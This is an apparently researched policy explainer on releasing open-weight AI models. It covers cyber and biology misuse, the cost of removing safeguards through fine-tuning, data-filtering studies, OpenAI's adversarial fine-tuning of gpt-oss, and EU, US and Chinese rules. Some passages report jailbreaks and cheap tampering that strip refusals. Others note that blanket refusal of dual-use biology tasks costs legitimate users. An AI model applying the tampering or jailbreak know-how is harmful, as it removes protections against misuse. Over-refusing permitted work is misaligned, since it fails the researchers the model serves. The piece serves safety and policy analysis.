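Finding more flaws also means publishing more fixes for attackers to study. According to Epoch AI, notable organisations published around 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The fixes protect people who update promptly, but they also give attackers more clues about flaws that remain on computers that haven't been updated.

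Most of the measured gains for defenders so far have come from closed models. Mozilla made its 271 fixes using a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, and an open release would have given attackers the model at the same time. But smaller software projects might not have been selected, and an open-weight model would be more useful to them.

### What attackers do with open models

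SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. It was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on that model.

The result matters most for people with little technical skill, because a skilled attacker could remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, so the model probably refuses some requests outside SaferAI's tests. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards on many subjects, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can still fix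 these models because they host them.

Criminals are already using such models in real attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined security-testing tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial APIs, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attackers broke into organisations' systems or put services out of action.

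The tools used in the attacks searched for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly tried weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks didn't rely on newly discovered flaws. The NCSC blamed weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years. AI made those weaknesses quicker to find and cheaper to exploit.

The NCSC's account doesn't show how many of these attacks depended on open weights. Some attackers used resold access to hosted models, and others might have done the same without an open model. Free automated attack tools also appeared in 2026, so better tools rather than better models may explain part of the rise. A separate NCSC report gives more specific evidence about adaptation. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been retraining open models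 to suit their intelligence needs instead of developing models from scratch.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists five factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The first is whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If attackers already have it, publishing helps them little and may let defenders catch up. The second is how well each side can understand and apply the knowledge. The other three concern remedies: how much extra effort people put into finding a remedy because of the publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

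Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, but the same factors apply to weights:

| Question | A flaw in a web browser | A dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get similar help without open weights? | Sometimes, through resold access to closed models | Partly, from published science and closed models |
| Can attackers use the help? | Yes, a model can write and test the attack | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
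| Can defenders use the same model to find a remedy? | Yes, it can search for flaws and suggest fixes | Partly, but experiments and trials still take time |
| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually, a change to the code | Not for every pathogen |
| How quickly can the remedy reach people? | Days or weeks, by automatic update | Months or years |

Shevlane and Dafoe observed that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defenders, but warned against assuming the same about AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar objection to the companies' July letter. According to Help Net Security, he agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but thought open access could help attackers more than defenders where attackers have a strong built-in advantage.

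In cyber defence, who gains depends on how quickly an organisation can apply a remedy, which varies widely. Mozilla can find a flaw, write a fix and send it to most of its users automatically. The organisations in the NCSC's account already had remedies available, such as stronger passwords, but hadn't applied them. A faster spread of hacking ability hurts these organisations most, and a free model that finds flaws won't help them much if they have nobody to fix them.

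### Why biology is different

Countermeasures take much longer in biology than in software. The first Covid-19 vaccines came into use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world's population had to wait longer. Open-weight models catch up in about four to seven months on many tests. Restricting a model with dangerous biological abilities may therefore not give defenders enough time to develop even one vaccine before a comparable open-weight model appears, though they could use a few months to improve disease surveillance or stockpile protective equipment.

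A short delay is less useful in biology than in browser security, and a release that enables an attack could do far more lasting harm. This strengthens the case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models altogether, for instance by filtering their training data.

Shevlane and Dafoe's second factor supports the opposite conclusion. A hacking model can carry out much of an attack itself, but someone with a biology model still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and recognise when an experiment has gone wrong. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 would attempt biology tasks doesn't show that a novice could turn its answers into a weapon. The tasks also had legitimate uses, so refusing them all would have made the model less helpful to medical researchers.

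Closed models have a clear advantage here because their developers can monitor how they are used. According to CBS News, the misuse of Claude that Anthropic discovered in 2026 included work that could support biological weapons development. If the model had been a downloaded one, its developer would probably never have known about the misuse.

Specialised biology models can have a very different balance of benefits and risks. Boltz-1, for example, is a rebuild of AlphaFold 3 that drug companies can use commercially. Predicting how a potential drug binds to a protein directly helps people develop treatments, but it would help an attacker much less than step-by-step guidance on growing and spreading a pathogen.

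## Can a release be designed to slow harmful adaptation?

A developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so any protection has to be built into the model or come from what the developer does before the release. In published experiments, reversing even the most durable built-in protections took less than $100 of computing time, though finding the right training data may cost much more. Holding the weights back can delay harmful adaptation by months.

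### Safeguards added at the end of training

Most developers teach a nearly finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can undo it. Researchers have tried to make models refuse dangerous requests, or forget dangerous knowledge, in ways that survive fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers test the methods, the best resist fine-tuning for only several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a small batch of examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

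These methods are hard to compare because each study uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If a model never learned something, adapting the model cannot recover that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology.

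They began by having a language model compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. Many of those documents were harmless, so a milder version passed the final stage's suspicious documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

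The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of sensitive biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text, more than ten times as much as the best late-stage safeguards in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid the late-stage safeguards. This is useful because many companies fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

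Even after a tenfold increase, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, and they expect obtaining the text to be the bigger obstacle. Their sensitive biology dataset, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. Nobody knows how good a dataset an attacker would need.

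The experiment also used models that were small and weak by current standards, and its multiple-choice questions about biology don't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what its developer removed.

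Circuit breaking, a late-stage safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, largely prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences held when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

How much this gap matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. But finding and understanding the right paper is often the hard part for a novice. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with expert knowledge would search better than one without it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

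Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Half of a large dataset probably still covers most of the same facts, so this result is only weak evidence against the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

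Filtering undesirable text out of the training data can also make a model harder to train to refuse correctly, according to two studies cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. A tendency such as rudeness, by contrast, needs no special knowledge, they suggest, and a model may have to recognise it to avoid it.

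### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

Some of a hacker's knowledge is specialised, such as the details of known flaws, but much of the rest is ordinary programming: reading code, running tools, and working out why something failed. Removing all of this from a model would ruin it for its main paying users. Even a narrower filter aimed at security flaws would hurt the people who fix them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering.

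OpenAI's tests support this view. When it gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, the scores barely improved. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. If a lack of general competence held gpt-oss back, a later model could become much better at hacking by becoming a better agent, whatever data its developer had filtered out.

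Attackers can also supply much of the information that was filtered out of a model's training data. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Mozilla had already published, and filtering its training data could not have blocked its access to them.

Even in biology, a model that reasons well may partly overcome a filter on dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) admits that a capable model might work out for itself what the filter removed. The start-up, which released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, is studying whether developers can separate dangerous knowledge from general intelligence.

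### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Specialised biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Databases label many of these sequences by organism, which makes it easier to decide what to leave out. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

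*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that a modest amount of further training restored some of Evo 2's missing ability. The improvement carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but much less to distant ones. Even before this training, the model held some relevant information despite the filter. Its predictions were still weak afterward, with an average correlation of about 0.16 with laboratory measurements of mutations, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

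It is hard to say how much the filter originally achieved without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in pairs, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering barely affected predictions about other proteins, and it worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36 percent of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 percent of the improvement for other proteins.

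Restoring the lost ability took under $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the sequences, but most are already public. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predicted protein behaviour, which is very different from measuring the ability to cause harm.

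The researchers find it somewhat encouraging that their models had to be trained on data from a family of viruses to model it well. If that holds more widely, restricting access to newly collected data on dangerous viruses could protect better than filtering alone. It would do little about data people have already downloaded.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For biology, OpenAI defines High capability as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

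Wallace and colleagues played the role of a hypothetical attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
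| With OpenAI's closed o3, which was below High | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse |
| With open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Most telling weakness | Worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

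OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability. Even before the extra training, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give its competitors' models the same harmful training. But the tests could have understated what an attacker might achieve, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and people can apply better methods to the same weights years later.

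Few developers publish tests like this. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a reported test of this kind before release. Thinking Machines has since done a similar fine-tuning study for Inkling. It also ran its own safety tests, and four outside organisations tested the model. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

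### The baseline rises with every release

A comparison with existing models becomes easier to pass each time someone publishes a stronger one. On outside biology tests, OpenAI's harmful versions of gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points. If five releases each beat the last by four points, no single step would look big, but the total gain would be 20 points. Özcan and colleagues call such a comparison "a moving target" as a basis for decisions and object that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight.

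The reply is that an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another one. R1 would still have been available if OpenAI had not published gpt-oss. OpenAI also didn't rely on this comparison alone, since its High threshold doesn't change when other companies release models. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small steps could take open models past a dangerous level, and they urge developers to consider absolute risk as well.

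A fixed threshold answers the objection only for developers that use one. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. The baseline now includes GLM-5.3, which can break into a browser, so a developer that looked only at marginal risk could justify releasing another model that does the same. Thinking Machines says matching existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

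### Publishing part of a system, or publishing it later

Withholding something slows only the people who need it:

| Release choice | Replication it slows | Replication it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without the data or recipe | Retraining from scratch | Copying, adapting, distillation |
| Recipe without the weights | Copying and adapting | Reimplementation, and retraining by anyone with enough computing power |
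| Smaller models first | Copying and adapting the largest model | Copying and adapting the smaller ones |
| Early access for vetted defenders only | Copying, adapting and most distillation | Independent development of a similar model |
| Public API or hosted fine-tuning before weights | Copying and unmonitored adaptation | Distillation from the model's answers |

Publishing weights without the training recipe is the most common of these choices, but it does almost nothing to slow misuse because fine-tuning doesn't require the recipe. Competitors without the recipe can also train their own models on the released model's outputs. For example, Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last stage of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

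A recipe without weights is a much better barrier against criminals, because few of them could pay for a large training run. The barrier lasts only until somebody who can pay shares the trained model. After the Boltz-1 team published its rebuild of AlphaFold 3, for example, nobody else had to repeat the training.

Releasing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, makes sense if only the largest model has the worrying abilities. Thinking Machines did the opposite with Inkling, publishing the full model's weights while it was still testing Inkling-Small. Small models can be dangerous too, as GLM-5.3-Flash's attack on Chrome showed.

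Giving defenders access first slows more kinds of replication than any other release design, because outsiders get neither the weights nor the model's outputs. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way. Once a developer opens an API to everyone, distillation can begin within a day, as MiniMax's use of Claude showed.

Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a further stage before the weights are released. Customers adapt the model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor for misuse and revoke access. Customers get much of the benefit of open weights, though misuse can go further than with an ordinary API. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the idea, since Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue comes from Tinker, a fine-tuning service.

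A developer could also publish most of the network and keep a few layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues say that outsiders can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and that nobody knows how much a developer would have to hold back to make reconstruction difficult. The arrangement is also slow, because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token.

Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could combine filtering with restricted access. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights, which it can delete before publication. Trusted users would get the complete model, and everyone else would get the version without those weights. A developer that filters its data would have to train two models to offer both versions. People with the public version could still try to train the missing knowledge back in,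 so the method would need the same outside testing as the others.

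## What do governments and developers now say about open release?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document much of what a replicator would want to know, but very little of it becomes public. American and Chinese policy focuses more on who gets the weights. By early December 2026, none of these governments had banned open release. In the industry's biggest public argument about open release, between Anthropic and most other large developers, neither side wanted a ban.

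### What the EU makes developers document

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Different audiences get different information:

| Who gets it | What the developer provides | Value to a replicator |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | Architecture, number of weights, training methods, reasons for the main design choices, data sources and filtering, training compute | High, but officials must keep it confidential |
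| Companies that build the model into their own products | Architecture, number of weights, technical requirements, type and origin of the training data | Low |
| The public | A summary of the training content | Very low |

The documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, is close to a training recipe. A competitor with access to it could skip some experiments but would still have to train the model.

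A rival that signed up as a customer might learn something from the documentation that the EU AI Act requires developers to give customers, such as the number of weights, which Carlini and colleagues couldn't extract through an API. But the Act lets developers protect their trade secrets, and a general description of an architecture wouldn't tell the rival how to build something like latent attention.

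The public summary follows a Commission template. The developer gives the amount of training text in very broad ranges, names the large public datasets it used and lists the websites it scraped most heavily. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 already knew roughly where OpenAI's text came from but lacked the filters, which developers don't have to describe in any detail under the template. Developers do have to disclose which other AI models generated training data, so one that had secretly distilled Claude would have to admit it or file a false summary.

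Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the files for regulators and product developers, but they must still provide the public summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption doesn't help people who want to retrain a model from scratch, because the developer no longer has to document its training method for anyone.

The AI Act's open-source exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights on each token, so at about six operations per weight per token, it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than V3's 14.8 trillion. K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence makes some companies sign a separate commercial agreement, and the Commission's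 guidelines don't count such licences as open source.

Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They may still publish the weights, but they need to find any problems first, because they can't recall the files.

### American policy on open weights

In July 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It said the government should collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act on it.

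The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, so the release of a stronger open model would have loosened the controls on closed models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) dates the end of the rule to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

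President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open models and told the Commerce Department to study Chinese ones for censorship and Communist Party talking points (New India Abroad, *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan*). Open weights don't appear in the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026. The omission may mean little, since the White House describes the strategy's lists as incomplete (The Next Web, *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, 2026).

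The administration has also left open weights out of its system for testing advanced models. Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for government tests before release, and on 4 August officials showed AI companies the resulting framework, which is voluntary and unpublished. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people who know its contents as saying that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

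The government reviews only closed models before release. This is a strange policy for anyone worried about misuse, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw weights it has released. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with China's.

The framework could do little about Chinese models because it relies on developers' cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Officials have instead looked at ways to discourage American customers from using Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November 2026 they were discussing whether to make companies disclose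 such use on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

Two Republican House committee chairs went further in November, recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies. The chairs also concluded that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so companies that gave up Chinese models would probably pay more. Neither proposal would keep the weights from a criminal or a foreign company.

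The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is meant to produce better American alternatives to Chinese open models. The Commerce Department would identify what is holding back the use of American open models and publish comparisons with Chinese ones. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full committee, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from its sponsor's office. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again.

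### Penalties for distillation

The same deadline applies to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the main attempt in Congress to punish distillation. The State Department would assess which foreign companies were extracting abilities from closed American models, and the government would publish a list of the offenders. It could then place them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or impose blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get around chip controls.

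The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass it.

The U.S. administration says it could already impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July, but by November officials had taken no punitive action against them, according to the Hindustan Times. Officials had good reason to hesitate, since sanctions could anger both Beijing and the American companies that rely on Chinese models.

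Sanctions would probably do more to slow a company's next model than to stop the spread of its existing ones. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts would have to stop selling access to Kimi K3, but hosts in other countries could keep selling it and people who had downloaded it could keep using it.

Lawmakers also have to define what they are punishing, because developers routinely train on other models' outputs, often legally, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of Congress introduced in October, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with industry on a definition of a distillation attack and voluntary standards for preventing one, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). A definition based on fraudulent accounts would be easier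 to apply than one based on the use of outputs, because it is rarely possible to tell from the student model alone where its training data came from.

Developers haven't waited for Congress to act. In October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation, which made Claude's reasoning harder to extract (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

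### China's draft export controls

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next theme was security and control, and that Chinese officials have long insisted on having these alongside openness. Some observers nevertheless concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

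Earlier that month, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the limits might cover only future models, and that withdrawing existing open-weight models would have no practical effect.

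On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that crossed any one of the thresholds below. ChinaTalk checked which models would qualify:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
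| 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen3.8 models |
| Global top ten on performance, usage, safety or another measure | Uncertain, because rankings disagree |

The compute threshold would have little effect for now. K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, more than five times what Z.ai used for GLM-5's base model. The size threshold covers K3 because it counts all 2.8 trillion weights, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

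"Core technology" includes not only weights but also the architecture, the source code and the methods for training a model and running it efficiently. DeepSeek's papers have spread this kind of knowledge to its competitors.

China's planned export controls would treat open releases more leniently. The controls wouldn't apply to technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a new model isn't public until it is released, so a large new release could still need a licence. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage companies to rush out their biggest models before the rules are final. Selling API access from China wouldn't count as an export.

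The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. A requirement for companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry took effect immediately, although registration isn't the same as a licence, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

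Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. The proposed ban may not explain Alibaba's decision, since the company had kept a top model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly three weeks after the draft ban appeared, so the proposal has not ended open releases of leading Chinese models.

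ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust and users around the world. That tradeoff suits a company that is behind, but a company that takes the lead has more to lose by giving away its methods, and its government has more reason to treat those methods as a national asset.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3's launch, and reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, also set off a dispute among American developers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. It had 77 signatories by 27 July (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, Amazon,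 Google and OpenAI signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that banning their release would still be a mistake, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and a country that relies on a few of them is vulnerable if one fails. The signatories want the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and tests. They also ask for targeted action against unlawful extraction through distillation, without restrictions on ordinary uses of the technique.

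Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open weights wouldn't help, because such a government could keep its best model secret. His second fear is misuse in cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make these attacks more likely, but that the same ban would do little to stop them because the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses.

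Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that the law should target illicit distillation specifically.

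The signatories and Amodei still disagree about who benefits most from wide access and when to look for danger. The signatories think broad access strengthens defenders, and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei thinks attackers may gain more, particularly in biology, and wants tests to settle the question before release. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports the signatories' view, while GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox support Amodei's. But waiting for demonstrated harm is much riskier with open weights than with closed models, because nobody can recall open weights after the harm occurs.

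Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many smaller signatories sell access to open models or build products with them. One is Replit, a coding company whose president, Michele Catasta, criticised the idea of a ban in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Google have less obvious motives, because they compete with open models. They gave up little by signing, though, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing their best weights.

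Anthropic depends on selling closed models, and cheap open ones threaten that business. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect itself. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denies that this is his aim. The measures he does support would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The testing requirement is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it would apply to Claude too.

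Amodei makes a stronger case that chip controls would keep China from overtaking the United States than that they would keep it from catching up. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, so even if chip controls kept China from taking the lead, Chinese developers could keep publishing models a few months behind the leading ones.

Amodei says mandatory tests would have to be global to work, and that means persuading the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it would also serve China's interests. The Chinese Commerce Ministry has cited misuse by "non-state actors" as a reason for its export controls, so the two governments share at least some worries.

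## How should a release decision weigh faster replication against the benefits?

Amodei and the July letter's signatories disagree about open weights in general, but a developer must decide about one model at a time. The usual starting point is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. This measure leaves out the benefits of release and can obscure the importance of timing, since a release often gives people sooner what they would have obtained later anyway.

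### Marginal risk as a decision rule

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the assessment of misuse risk into six steps. The assessor identifies a threat and who might carry it out, estimates how much of that harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

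They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, because it came more than two years before GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox. An assessment of marginal risk should therefore include the date it was made.

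The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a web search and very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards people regularly get past. Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete rule for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

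Small increases can also add up when no model is stronger than the last. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects another to publish soon. Each can correctly conclude that its own release would add little. But if all four publish, attackers get a capability they would not have if none did. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed the level at which release is acceptable. Such reviews help only if developers also have some fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold.

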